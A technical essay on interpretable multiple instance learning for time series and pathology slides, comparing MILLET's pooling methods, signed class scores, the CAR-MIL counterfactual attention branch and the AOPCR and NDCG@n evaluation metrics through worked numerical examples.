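Attention and additive pooling compute the same function. Conjunctive pooling differs only in multiplying the bias by the average attention weight. In the example, all three share a term of 0.0525. Attention and additive pooling add the full bias of 0.5 and give a logit of 0.5525. The average attention weight is 0.475, so conjunctive pooling adds 0.2375 and gives 0.29, as before.

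This weakens Early and colleagues' argument for training the attention and the classifier side by side. With a linear classifier, shrinking an embedding before classification has the same effect as shrinking its score afterwards, apart from the bias, so the classifier in additive pooling has almost no extra information to rely on.

It also means that a MILLET model with attention pooling has a signed, class-specific value for each time point, a × w · z. Early and colleagues instead used the attention weights alone as the model's explanation, and these did badly in their tests of explanation quality. That result applies to the attention weights, not to other explanations the model can provide, such as a × w · z.

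Handling the bias differently affects both the prediction and the map. If attention is close to zero everywhere in a series, conjunctive pooling brings every logit close to zero, so all classes come out about equally likely. Additive pooling leaves little but the biases, so it favours the class with the largest one. Conjunctive pooling also gives a cleaner map, because a time point with almost no attention gets a score near zero. In the example, time point 1 has an attention weight of only 0.1. Its conjunctive score is 0.02, while its additive score is 0.1 × (−0.3) + 0.5 = 0.47, nearly all of it from the bias.

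Early and colleagues' formula for the additive map deals with this by multiplying each score by its attention weight again, which lowers the score of time point 1 to 0.047. But the prediction applies each weight only once, so the scores on the map average to 0.34 instead of the logit, 0.55. For additive pooling in MILLET, the scores before this second multiplication are the exact decomposition of the logit.

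None of these identities holds for a non-linear classifier. Suppose each embedding is a single number and the classifier is f(z) = max(0, z − 1), which outputs 0 until z reaches 1 and then rises. A series has two time points, with embeddings 0 and 4, and both attention weights are 0.5.

| Pooling | Calculation | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | f((0 + 4) / 2) = f(2) | 1.00 |
| Instance | (f(0) + f(4)) / 2 = (0 + 3) / 2 | 1.50 |
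| Attention | f((0 + 2) / 2) = f(1) | 0.00 |
| Additive | (f(0) + f(2)) / 2 = (0 + 1) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Conjunctive | (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3) / 2 | 0.75 |

All five logits differ. Someone could still apply f to each embedding in the network with average pooling, but the resulting scores, 0 and 3, average to 1.5, while the network's logit is 1. Swapping the order of addition and classification changes the model in Additive MIL, where g is non-linear, but changes only the map in MILLET.

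### An unexplained gap in the results

If two pooling methods compute the same function, models that use them should be about equally accurate. This can be checked against the results of Early and colleagues, who tested every combination of encoder and pooling method on 85 data sets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series problems. Each figure is the average accuracy of an ensemble, which combines the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points.

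| Pooling | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.828 | 0.843 | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Instance | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| Attention | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.827 |
| Additive | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| Conjunctive | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.856 | 0.846 |

Most results in the table fit the algebra. Average and instance pooling never differ by more than 0.002, and the same is true of attention and additive pooling with ResNet and InceptionTime. With FCN, however, attention pooling scores 0.781 and additive pooling scores 0.835. These two models have the same layers and number of parameters, and Early and colleagues used the same random seeds for all models, so chance is not an obvious explanation.

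Early and colleagues also ranked the models on each data set. Attention FCN's average rank was 14.9, slightly better than the 15.1 for FCN with average pooling, even though its average accuracy was much lower. This suggests that it did about as well as plain FCN on most data sets and failed badly on a few. An accuracy 50 percentage points lower on nine data sets would be enough to produce the whole gap to additive pooling.

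Attention FCN's AUROC on the UCR archive, which measures how well the scores for a class rank the series that belong to it above those that don't, was 0.927, against 0.929 for plain FCN. A model can rank series well and still choose the wrong class if the logits of one class are consistently too high or too low. Such an error would fit attention FCN's results, but they don't show what would cause it. Attention FCN does not fall behind on WebTraffic, the synthetic data set from section one, where it scored 0.820 and additive FCN scored 0.814. Until someone finds the cause of attention pooling's low average on the UCR archive, that average is weak evidence against the method.

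### The cost in accuracy and time

Conjunctive pooling raised accuracy by 0.005 on average, mostly because of a 0.010 gain with FCN, the weakest encoder. The gains were 0.002 with ResNet and 0.003 with InceptionTime. With InceptionTime, conjunctive pooling matched or beat average pooling on 48 of the 85 data sets. It tended to do worse where there were few training series and better where there were many. InceptionTime with conjunctive pooling came close in accuracy to the strongest other methods in the comparison, Hydra-MR at 0.857 and HC2 at 0.860. HC2 combines many classifiers and needs much more computation.

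Only part of the small gain comes from pooling. MILLET's versions also add information about each point's position, pad the ends of the series differently and use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Early and colleagues added these changes one at a time on the three data sets where MILLET had improved most, and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

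| Model | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One network with average pooling | 0.867 |
| With conjunctive pooling | 0.875 |
| With position information | 0.881 |
| With different padding | 0.903 |
| With dropout | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.929 |

Changing the pooling accounts for less than a fifth of the improvement before the ensemble. The table is only a rough guide to how much each change matters because, as Early and colleagues point out, the size of each step depends partly on the order in which they made the changes.

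Meyer, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, in *A Deep Dive into Alternatives to the Global Average Pooling*, trained 135,520 models to compare 20 ways of combining embeddings, in four kinds of network and on 154 data sets. They found that none of the alternatives, which included taking the maximum, averaging separate segments of the series, and using a recurrent network to combine the time points, was significantly more accurate than average pooling. They did not test instance, additive or conjunctive pooling, but their result makes it less likely that a gain of 0.005 reflects a real advantage.

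Training choices can matter more than the pooling method. In *SEA-Net*, Rehman and Mondal (2026) retrained InceptionTime with conjunctive pooling using MILLET's released code. They trained for about a quarter as long, held back part of the larger training sets to decide when to stop, and softened the training labels slightly. The model scored 0.827 on the 85 UCR data sets, compared with the published 0.845 for single networks (the 0.856 in the table above is for the ensemble). This shortfall of 0.018 is more than three times the average gain from conjunctive pooling. They asked MILLET's developers about it and got no reply. When they used MILLET's original training settings on WebTraffic, they came much closer to the published result, scoring 0.918 against 0.924.

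On WebTraffic, average pooling scored a mean of 0.850 across the three encoders. Early and colleagues report that MILLET raised this to 0.874, but that is the figure for attention pooling, which in their design gives no class scores for time points. Additive pooling averaged 0.871, conjunctive pooling 0.869 and instance pooling 0.861. FCN again improved most, rising from 0.756 to 0.818 with conjunctive pooling, while ResNet fell from 0.860 to 0.850. InceptionTime had the best single result, 0.940, with either additive or conjunctive pooling. With average pooling it scored 0.934, which means it classified three fewer of the 500 test series correctly.

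The scores helped to explain the remaining errors. Conjunctive InceptionTime was 86% to 100% accurate on nine of the ten WebTraffic classes, but only 76% accurate on series with a smooth artificial peak. When it misclassified these series, it usually labelled them "none", the class for normal traffic. In some of them, the scores for "peak" were positive in exactly the right place, but the total evidence for "none" was larger. The wrong label alone would not have shown that the model had detected the peak.

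The extra computation is small. Early and colleagues measured it on a data set of fish outlines with 463 time points per series. Instance pooling needs no extra parameters because it only reorders two steps of the original network. The three methods with attention add about a thousand parameters, which is 0.4% of the total for FCN and 0.2% for the larger encoders. With InceptionTime, training took up to 6% longer. Prediction took up to 7.5% longer, at 8.06 milliseconds for additive pooling compared with 7.50 for average pooling.

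Rehman and Mondal conclude that making an interpretable model small enough for a microcontroller requires shrinking the encoder, because the attention step accounts for only 1,041 of the 423,707 parameters in MILLET with InceptionTime on WebTraffic. Their model, SEA-Net, does this with 41,324 parameters and still scores every time point before pooling. Its accuracy on the UCR archive was 0.810, 0.017 below their retrained MILLET. A wider version with 36% fewer parameters than MILLET reached 0.829, so the loss of accuracy seems to come from the small size.

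### Changing the conjunctive formula

Rehman and Mondal identify three weaknesses in conjunctive pooling. All classes share one attention weight per time point, although a time point may matter for only some classes. The attention weights don't sum to a fixed total, so the size of the logits may depend on the length of the series. Averaging over every time point also dilutes short events, such as the lone premature heartbeats in section one.

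The objection about length is the least convincing. Conjunctive pooling divides by the number of time points, so repeating a series end to end would leave the logit roughly unchanged. Extra length lowers the logit when it contains no evidence, which is the dilution problem again. Within each UCR data set that MILLET used, all series have the same length, so the model never compares long series with short ones.

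To deal with the shared weight, Rehman and Mondal gave each time point a separate attention weight for every class. With the same wide encoder on 84 UCR data sets, this version scored 0.827 and MILLET's pooling scored 0.822. To deal with dilution, they averaged only the highest weighted scores for each class, usually the top 10%. On WebTraffic, this top-k pooling raised accuracy by 0.016 with one encoder and 0.029 with another. Repeated training runs of the same model varied by about as much, so Rehman and Mondal do not claim an improvement in accuracy, but they do report that the maps located the known events better.

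Top-k pooling can discard strong evidence against a class. In the four-point example, the products are 2.70, 0.04, 0.02 and −1.60. Keeping only the two highest drops the −1.60 and gives a logit of 1.37, where conjunctive pooling gave 0.29. By Rehman and Mondal's formula, the map still shows the products for all time points, including those left out of the prediction. A reader could then see a large negative score at time point 3 and conclude that it lowered the logit, when it contributed nothing. An exact map for top-k pooling would have to set every unselected time point to zero.

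Some of Rehman and Mondal's more elaborate designs did worse. One blends conjunctive pooling with a second calculation that focuses on time points similar to the strongest one. It starts training at 95% conjunctive pooling and could in principle return to it completely, so it should be able to do at least as well. With four different encoders it scored 0.860, 0.824, 0.736 and 0.556 on WebTraffic, the worst results of any pooling method they tried. They attribute this to the training objective, which did nothing to push the blend back towards conjunctive pooling.

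## Evidence for and against a class

Early, Evers and Ramchurn say that an explanation should answer a "which" question (which instances matter) and a "what" question (what outcome each instance supports). Signed scores can answer both, but the sign is harder to interpret when there are more than two classes.

### One digit, four classes

To answer both questions, an explanation needs a score for every pair of instance and class. For a bag of k instances and a class c, Early, Evers and Ramchurn define the explanation as a list of scores φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_k, one per instance. A score is positive if the instance supports class c and negative if it refutes class c. Scores with larger absolute values indicate more important instances.

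One experiment used bags of about 30 handwritten digits. A bag's class depends on whether it contains an 8, a 9, both or neither, and other digits are irrelevant. Each 8 is therefore evidence for the classes "8 only" and "both", and against "9 only" and "neither".

| Digit | "Neither" | "8 only" | "9 only" | "Both" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | refutes | supports | refutes | supports |
| 9 | refutes | refutes | supports | supports |
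| Any other | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |

In one bag that contained an 8 and a 9, the attention weights highlighted both digits. Signed scores from MILLI, a post-hoc method that deletes groups of instances, also highlighted both, but they showed in addition that the 8 was evidence against the class "9 only" and the 9 was evidence against the class "8 only".

The "what" question is trivial for some data. Early, Evers and Ramchurn also used photographs of household objects, each cut into about 30 segments. No photograph showed objects from more than one positive class, so anyone who knew a photograph's class and its important segments also knew which class those segments supported.

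In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) define the learning problem with evidence scores instead of hidden instance labels. An instance's score for a given bag label can be positive, negative or zero, and it may depend on the other instances in the bag. They argue that this suits pathology better than a fixed label for each patch. For example, the same slide can show a strong immune response, which points to longer survival, and an aggressive tumour pattern, which points to shorter survival.

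### Where zero lies

Suppose a model gives an 8 the scores −1, +1, −1 and +1 for "neither", "8 only", "9 only" and "both", which matches the table. Adding 2 to all four scores makes them +1, +3, +1 and +3, so the 8 appears to support every class, including "neither", even though the model's predictions have not changed.

The reason is the softmax function, which turns the logits L of the classes into probabilities. If an instance adds the same extra amount δ to every logit, the probability of class c becomes

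exp(L_c + δ) / (exp(L₁ + δ) + exp(L₂ + δ) + …)

Every term contains the factor exp(δ), which cancels, so only differences between classes affect the probabilities. The claim that an instance supports class c is therefore meaningful only relative to other classes.

A linear classifier shows how a whole model can have this freedom. Adding the same vector v to the weight vector of every class adds v · z to all the class scores of an instance with embedding z. The probabilities for every possible bag stay the same, but v · z differs between instances, so the change can alter both the ranking of the instances for a class and the signs of their scores.

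Training on bag labels does little to determine the zero point of the raw scores, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. In plain gradient descent, the updates to a linear classifier's weight vectors sum to zero across classes, so the sum of the vectors keeps its random starting value. Part of each raw score is therefore left over from initialisation. Weight decay shrinks that part by pulling all weights towards zero.

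In *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in models that add up one curve per input feature. They drew the curves of six models with three classes and a single feature. The curves all rise in one model, all fall in another and oscillate in a third, yet all six models make identical predictions. As the feature increases, the probability of class A rises and those of B and C fall. Someone who saw only the model in which the curves for A and B rise would wrongly conclude that B becomes more likely. The problem does not arise with two classes and a single logit, because the probability always rises and falls with the logit.

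A sign can mislead about a single time point. In an invented example, a model has to decide which of three appliances produced a record of electricity use that contains one spike.

| Appliance | Logit from the rest of the record | Contribution of the spike | Probability without the spike | Probability with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washing machine | 2.0 | +0.4 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Tumble dryer | 0.0 | +1.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
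| Dishwasher | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The spike's contribution to "washing machine" is positive, but it lowers the probability of that class, because it adds much more to "tumble dryer".

One fix is to centre the scores by subtracting the instance's average across classes. Here the average is 0.6, and the centred contributions are −0.2, +0.9 and −0.7. Centring removes any amount shared by all classes, so two models that differ only in such a shift produce the same map. For this record, the signs of the centred contributions also match the directions of the changes in probability.

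An input can raise a class's probability even when its centred score for that class is negative. If the rest of the record strongly favoured "dishwasher", with logits of 0, 0 and 4, the same spike would raise the probability of "washing machine" from 1.8% to 2.7%, despite its centred score of −0.2 for that class. The spike lowers the probability of "dishwasher" so much that both other classes gain. A centred score also depends on the list of classes. If the model had a fourth class to which the spike contributed −3.0, the average contribution would fall to −0.3 and the centred score for "washing machine" would become +0.7.

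Taking the difference between two classes' contributions avoids both difficulties. The spike contributes 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1 to "washing machine" relative to "tumble dryer", which multiplies the odds of "washing machine" against "tumble dryer" by exp(−1.1), or about a third. Relative to "dishwasher", the spike contributes +0.5 to "washing machine". These numbers do not depend on the other classes or on the rest of the record. However, ten classes make 45 pairs, so a reader has to choose which pair to compare. For a wrong prediction, the natural choice is the predicted class and the true one.

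A different kind of centring, common in statistics, does not solve this problem. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) explains that adding a constant to one term of a sum and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged. The usual fix is to make each term average zero over the data and keep the remainder as a separate bias, which would also settle where to put the constant b in MILLET's classifier. But if a shift shared by all classes varies between instances, this centring removes only its average and leaves the variation in the scores.

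### Washing machines and missed peaks

The appliance example is based on a real data set in the UCR archive. Early and colleagues used MILLET's scores to work out what their model had learned about each appliance. Long periods of use just above zero counted towards "washing machine", spikes above five towards "tumble dryer", and long periods just below five towards "dishwasher". One record that the model classified as a washing machine also contained short spikes above five, which had negative scores.

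MILLET's formulas do not centre the scores across classes, so the spikes' negative scores alone don't show that they lowered the probability of "washing machine". The finding that such spikes count towards "tumble dryer" makes it much more plausible that they did. The difference between the two class scores at each spike would show whether that spike favoured a dryer over a washing machine.

Signed scores can also separate two kinds of mistake. In some of the WebTraffic series with missed peaks, as section three described, the model detected the peak but the rest of the series outweighed it. Different pooling might help in these cases. In another series that Early and colleagues plotted, the added peak was hard to detect because it was very small and close to a natural one. Fixing that kind of mistake needs a better encoder or more data.

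When a model averages scores over 1,008 time points, many weak scores can easily outweigh the strong scores from a peak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a peak covers 50 points and each scores 1.5 higher for "peak" than for "none". The other 958 points are ordinary traffic, and each scores only 0.1 higher for "none". The differences add up to 75 in favour of "peak" and 95.8 in favour of "none", so the model predicts "none", even though none of those 958 scores would stand out on a map.

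Hense and colleagues describe a similar error on a slide of a head and neck tumour, which their model wrongly predicted was not infected with human papillomavirus (HPV). They explained the prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that distributes the output for a class backwards through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. The resulting map showed evidence for HPV along the border of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found more immune cells at the border, which is a known but unreliable sign of the infection. The attention map did not separate the two regions.

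For a model with attention pooling and a linear classifier, this method treats the attention weights as constants, and the result for each embedding reduces to a × w · z, the same signed value derived in section three. The slide model was a transformer, so the backward pass also has to trace the information that patches exchange before pooling.

### A second attention map that disagrees

*CAR-MIL*, from September 2026, tries to make attention show evidence for and against a prediction. The model has two attention branches, which receive the same embeddings and pass their pooled vectors to the same classifier. Each branch computes its attention weights with its own scoring network. The main branch makes the prediction. The counterfactual branch learns attention scores that are close to the main branch's but lead the classifier towards a different answer. Its attention map is meant to show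 the evidence against the prediction.

Training minimises a sum of three terms, with α and λ setting the strength of the second and third:

loss = classification + α × difference + λ × distance

- Classification is the usual loss for predicting the bag label, applied to the main branch.
- Difference compares the branches. It subtracts the counterfactual logits from the main ones, class by class, and applies the usual classification loss to the results. If the main logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the counterfactual ones are 1, 2 and 0, the differences are 2, −1 and 0. When the first class is the true one, the loss is only 0.17, because switching branches costs that class the most.
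- Distance is the average absolute gap between the two branches' attention scores before softmax. An alternative version uses the angle between the two lists of scores.

The difference term passes through softmax, so an amount shared by all classes cancels there too. Training rewards the counterfactual branch for weakening the true class relative to the other classes, regardless of the signs of the raw scores.

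### What the score of 89.7 measures

The test on four-class bags uses a metric from Hense and colleagues. It ranks the digits by their scores for a class and computes the area under the precision-recall curve, treating the supporting digits as positives. It then reverses the ranking, does the same for the refuting digits, and averages the two areas. *CAR-MIL* reports 89.7 out of 100, compared with 53.1 for plain attention and 76.8 for the patch scores of an additive model.

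The paper also reports the area for supporting digits alone. The metric is a plain average, so the area for refuting digits can be found by subtraction.

| Scores | Supporting digits | Refuting digits | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 30.6 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
| Plain attention | 86.8 | 19.4 | 53.1 |
| Additive patch scores | 76.4 | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| Plain attention model, one digit at a time | 87.9 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
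| CAR-MIL | 86.8 | 92.6 | 89.7 |

CAR-MIL is no better than plain attention at finding digits that support a class. Its whole advantage comes from finding digits that refute a class, where plain attention does worse than chance. For plain attention, the test looks for refuting digits by ranking them from lowest attention to highest. This puts 8s and 9s last, because they get high attention whichever class they refute.

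The fourth row uses the same trained model as the second, but the researchers gave it each digit alone in a bag and used its prediction as the score instead of its attention weights. That raised the average from 53.1 to 87.7, two points below CAR-MIL. The plain model had therefore learned most of what the digits support and refute, but its attention weights did not show it. The additive scores varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6, so their average does not reliably indicate what a well-trained additive model can do.

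The digit task is also an odd test of evidence against a prediction, because no digit is evidence against the label of its own bag. A 9 is evidence against "8 only", but a bag with a 9 never has that label. The half of the metric that covers refuting evidence can therefore only measure evidence against other classes, such as an 8's evidence against "neither". Hense and colleagues designed a task that does contain evidence against the correct label. A bag is positive if it has more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9, so a positive bag can still contain a 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, plain attention scored 0.45, barely above the 0.42 for random scores, and relevance propagation scored 0.91. CAR-MIL was not tested on this task.

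### Reporting evidence or creating it

Training pushes the counterfactual branch to weaken the true class in every bag, whether or not the bag contains anything that speaks against it. The *CAR-MIL* paper includes a formula that shows what happens in a bag without such evidence. For a linear classifier, let d be an instance's score for the true class minus its score for a rival class. Slightly raising the instance's attention score changes the gap between the two logits at the rate

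a × (d − average of d)

where a is the instance's attention weight and the average uses the attention weights of the whole bag. Here is an invented bag in which every instance favours the true class.

| Instance | Attention weight | d | Effect of more attention on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | +2.0 | +0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | +1.0 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.23 |

The average of d is 1.34. The counterfactual branch can narrow the gap by moving attention from A to B and C. Its map would then highlight two instances that support the true class, though less strongly than A does. An irrelevant patch can look like evidence against cancer in the same way. The paper partly acknowledges this when it describes the counterfactual map of a breast cancer slide as showing "refuting or neutral evidence", but a doctor would want to know whether a bright patch is refuting or neutral.

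The four-class bags show more directly that a class's logit can rise without evidence for that class. In bags with both an 8 and a 9, the counterfactual branch most often raised the logit for "8 only" (62% of the time), which makes sense if it gives the 9s less attention. In bags with an 8 and no 9, the logit that rose most was always "both". These bags contain no evidence for a 9, so the rise did not come from a 9 that the main branch overlooked. Perhaps 8s share the attention with 9s in bags labelled "both", and the classifier associates the weaker signal from the 8s with that class.

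The map also depends on how training measures distance. On breast cancer slides, the two branches' attention had a correlation of −0.67 when the distance was the average gap, so the counterfactual map was largely the inverse of the main map. With the angle-based distance, the correlation averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.63, a range wide enough to include near-opposites and near-copies. If the map reflected only the evidence in the slide, the choice of distance should matter much less.

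The counterfactual branch may still be useful in training. On five sets of slides, CAR-MIL was about as accurate as the plain attention model or better, with balanced accuracy rising from 38.2% to 43.1% on the hardest set. But the map of its counterfactual weights is not strictly an inherent explanation, because the main branch predicts without using them.

For a linear classifier, multiplying each instance's attention weight in the main branch by d shows evidence on both sides more directly. The product is the instance's exact contribution to the gap between two classes, apart from the bias. In the bag above, the contributions are +1.00, +0.30 and +0.04, which correctly shows no evidence against the true class. The CAR-MIL experiments did not include this score. The closest available result is from Hense and colleagues, whose relevance propagation scored 0.91 on the four-class bags with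 an ordinary attention model and no second branch.

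## Testing whether the scores are faithful and well placed

Researchers test a map of scores in two main ways. They test faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring inputs and measuring how far the model's output falls, and they test localisation by comparing the high scores with the known location of the evidence. A map can do well on one test and badly on the other, most clearly when the model relies on a wrong cue.

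### The blue squares

In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) took slides of lymph nodes, some with breast cancer metastases, and added a blue square to every slide without cancer, imitating a pathologist's pen mark. An attention model trained on these slides classified the test slides perfectly, and its attention weights were high on the tumours. But removing the tumours from the slides did not change the predictions, because the model relied on whether there was a square.

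The attention map was well placed but unfaithful. A faithful map of a healthy slide would highlight the square, and so would agree poorly with a pathologist's annotations. On a cancerous slide, a faithful map would have almost nothing to highlight, since the model responds to the absence of a square. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues searched one cancerous slide for the patches that most raised the model's output for cancer. The largest increase from any patch was 0.02, compared with 0.09 for a model trained on the unaltered slides.

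*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* uses separate terms for the two properties. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. The review argues that clinical trust requires both.

### AOPCR and NDCG@n

Early and colleagues measured both properties for MILLET. Their measure of faithfulness is AOPCR, short for "area over the perturbation curve to random". It ranks the t time points of a series by their scores for a class, removes them from the top down, and records the model's output F for that class after each removal:

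AOPC = average over j = 1, …, t − 1 of [F(whole series) − F(series without its top j points)]

AOPCR = AOPC for the map's order − AOPC for a random order

In the four-point series from section three, the weighted scores were 0.02, 2.70, −1.60 and 0.04, and the logit was their average, 0.29. This example assumes that removing a point leaves the scores of the remaining points unchanged.

| Points removed | Points left | Logit | Drop |
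| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.29 | – |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | −0.51 | 0.80 |
| 2, 4 | 1, 3 | −0.79 | 1.08 |
| 2, 4, 1 | 3 | −1.60 | 1.89 |

The drops average 1.26. Removing points at random leaves the expected average of the rest unchanged, so the random order has an expected AOPC of 0 and the AOPCR is 1.26. In a real network, removing points at random usually lowers the prediction too, which is why AOPCR subtracts the random order's AOPC.

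Running the model after every removal would be slow. Early and colleagues removed points in blocks of 5% of the series, stopped at 50%, and averaged over three random orders. Because they stopped at 50%, the test never reaches the bottom half of the ranking. A map could place the evidence against a class quite wrongly within that half and still get the same AOPCR.

The measure of localisation, NDCG@n (normalised discounted cumulative gain), requires labels for the time points. If n points belong to the known region, a perfect map ranks them in the first n places. Each place j in the ranking has a weight of 1/log₂(j + 1), so the top places count most:

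NDCG@n = (sum of the weights of the places, up to n, that hold a point from the region) / (sum of the weights of all n places)

With n = 3, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5, which sum to 2.13. If only the points ranked first and third lie in the region, the map scores (1 + 0.5) / 2.13 = 0.70. If only the second and third do, it scores 0.53. Only the order of the points matters, so the size and sign of their individual scores have no direct effect. A random order scores n/t on average, which is the share of the series that the region covers.

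### A week of invented web traffic

NDCG@n needs a data set with known evidence, so Early and colleagues made one called WebTraffic. Each series starts as a skewed daily wave with random noise, multiplied by a weekly wave that raises traffic at the weekend. The height, timing and shape of the daily wave vary from series to series. The generator leaves one class unchanged and adds a signature to each of the other nine.

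| Class | Signature |
| --- | --- |
| None | no change |
| Spikes | about 1% of points, scattered over the week, jump up or down |
| Flip | a window runs backwards in time |
| Skew | one side of a window stretches and the other shrinks |
| Noise | a window has extra noise |
| Cutoff | traffic in a window falls to almost nothing |
| Average | a moving average smooths a window |
| Wander | a window drifts steadily up or down |
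| Peak | a window has a smooth bump |
| Trough | a window has a smooth dip |

Each signature except spikes occupies one randomly placed window of 36 to 288 points (a quarter of a day to two days). The training and test sets each contain 50 series per class.

Early and colleagues compared MILLET's maps with those from class activation mapping, applied to the ordinary networks with average pooling, and from SHAP, applied to the MILLET models. Each cell lists AOPCR, then NDCG@n.

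| Method | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class activation mapping | 12.8 / 0.532 | 21.0 / 0.582 | 12.5 / 0.707 | 15.4 / 0.607 |
| SHAP, best result | 2.0 / 0.283 | 0.0 / 0.257 | −4.0 / 0.259 | −0.7 / 0.266 |
| MILLET, best result | 14.5 / 0.540 | 24.9 / 0.591 | 13.2 / 0.704 | 17.5 / 0.612 |

The MILLET row overstates what any one design achieved, because it takes the best pooling method separately for each encoder and each measure. With FCN, for example, the AOPCR of 14.5 comes from additive pooling and the localisation score of 0.540 from instance pooling. Instance pooling alone averages 16.4 for AOPCR and 0.609 for localisation, and additive pooling averages 16.6 and 0.602. Class activation mapping averages 15.4 and 0.607, so using either pooling method instead raises AOPCR slightly and hardly changes localisation. Conjunctive pooling with InceptionTime,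 which was among the most accurate models, had an AOPCR of 11.1, below the 12.5 for class activation mapping.

SHAP did badly with 500 samples for 1,008 time points, scoring worse than a random order on AOPCR and only somewhat better on NDCG@n. Its negative AOPCR means that removing points in SHAP's order damaged the prediction less than removing them at random. Its NDCG@n was 0.266, whereas a random order would score about 0.16 for signatures in a window, which cover 16% of a series on average. One possible reason the two measures differ is that random removal roughens the whole series, while removal guided by a map with some clustering leaves long stretches intact.

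### The model and the readout

The 85 UCR data sets have no labels for time points, so Early and colleagues could compute only AOPCR for them. These are the results for ensembles of five networks.

| Map | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class activation mapping | 6.53 | 6.45 | 4.14 | 5.71 |
| Attention weights | 0.47 | 1.51 | −0.94 | 0.35 |
| Instance | 6.93 | 5.90 | 3.97 | 5.60 |
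| Additive | 6.30 | 5.87 | 5.08 | 5.75 |
| Conjunctive | 6.50 | 6.01 | 4.76 | 5.76 |

Conjunctive pooling differs from class activation mapping by 0.05 and from attention weights by 5.41. Both gaps are about what one would expect from the algebra for linear classifiers in section three. The class-specific maps all start from w · z, so they could differ a lot only if attention reordered the points a lot.

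The models in the attention row compute the same function as additive pooling and, with ResNet and InceptionTime, are equally accurate. They differ in the readout, which is the quantity shown on the map. In the four-point example, the attention weights are 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so ranking by them removes point 3 second, although that point counts against the class. This lowers the AOPCR from 1.26 to 0.44 with no change to the model. The obvious way to check this explanation is to compute AOPCR for the signed value a × w · z in the attention models, which Early and colleagues did not do.

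The experiment from section three that added MILLET's components one at a time also suggests that the pooling step has little effect on AOPCR. The scores below are for the same three data sets, and the first model's map comes from class activation mapping.

| Model | AOPCR |
| --- | --- |
| One network with average pooling | 1.59 |
| With conjunctive pooling | 1.37 |
| With position information | 0.84 |
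| With different padding | 2.06 |
| With dropout | 3.16 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 2.85 |

Conjunctive pooling lowered the score slightly, and the gains came from the padding and the dropout. The original networks padded the ends of each series with zeros, which Early and colleagues found biased the models towards the start and end. MILLET repeats the boundary value instead. Early and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether the same two changes would improve class activation mapping by as much.

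### Logits have no fixed scale

A probability cannot fall by more than 1, so an AOPCR of 17.5 must measure drops in logits. Doubling every weight and bias in a linear classifier doubles its logits. The predicted classes and each map's ranking of the points stay the same, but the AOPCR doubles. When a network fits its training data perfectly, its logits tend to keep growing as training continues, because larger logits still lower the loss slightly. A difference in AOPCR between two models may therefore reflect a difference in their confidence.

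This casts doubt on the trade-off that Early and colleagues report, in which interpretability falls as encoders become more complex. On the UCR archive, AOPCR was lowest for InceptionTime, the most complex and most accurate encoder. On WebTraffic, InceptionTime again had the lowest AOPCR for class activation mapping, but it had by far the highest NDCG@n, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, at 0.707 compared with 0.532 for FCN.

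Using a single logit causes another problem. As section four explained, only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If removing a stretch of a series lowers the logits of all classes equally, the AOPCR rises even though the prediction has not changed.

Comparing several maps of one trained model avoids the problem of scale, but comparisons between models are harder to interpret. In *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*, Chraki, Marza and Christodoulidis trained an attention model with counterfactual interventions and found that dropping its most attended patches lowered its confidence more than in a standard attention model. The new attention weights may well be more faithful, but the same result could occur if the new model loses confidence more easily whichever patches are dropped.

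### What removal does to the rest

Removing an instance from an average also changes the number that the total is divided by. In the four-point example, point 4 contributes +0.010 to the logit, so it is evidence for the class. Yet removing it raises the logit from 0.29 to 0.37, the average of the other three scores. Removing a score lowers the average only if that score is above the average, even though any score above zero counts in favour of the class.

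Softmax attention has a similar effect. If patch k has attention weight a and class score s, and the slide's logit is L, removing the patch and rescaling the other weights lowers the logit by

a × (s − L) / (1 − a)

On a slide with a logit of 2, a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a score of 1.5 contributes +0.15, but removing it raises the logit to 2.06. An exact decomposition can therefore get less than the best possible score on a removal test.

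Time series pose a further problem because the encoder mixes neighbouring points. When the test removes points, the readings on either side of each gap become neighbours, which may create jumps that never occurred in training. Early and colleagues kept the original position information for the remaining points, which helps the model place them but does not restore the shape of the curve. A drop in the output can therefore mean that the removed points mattered, or only that the remaining series is unlike the training data.

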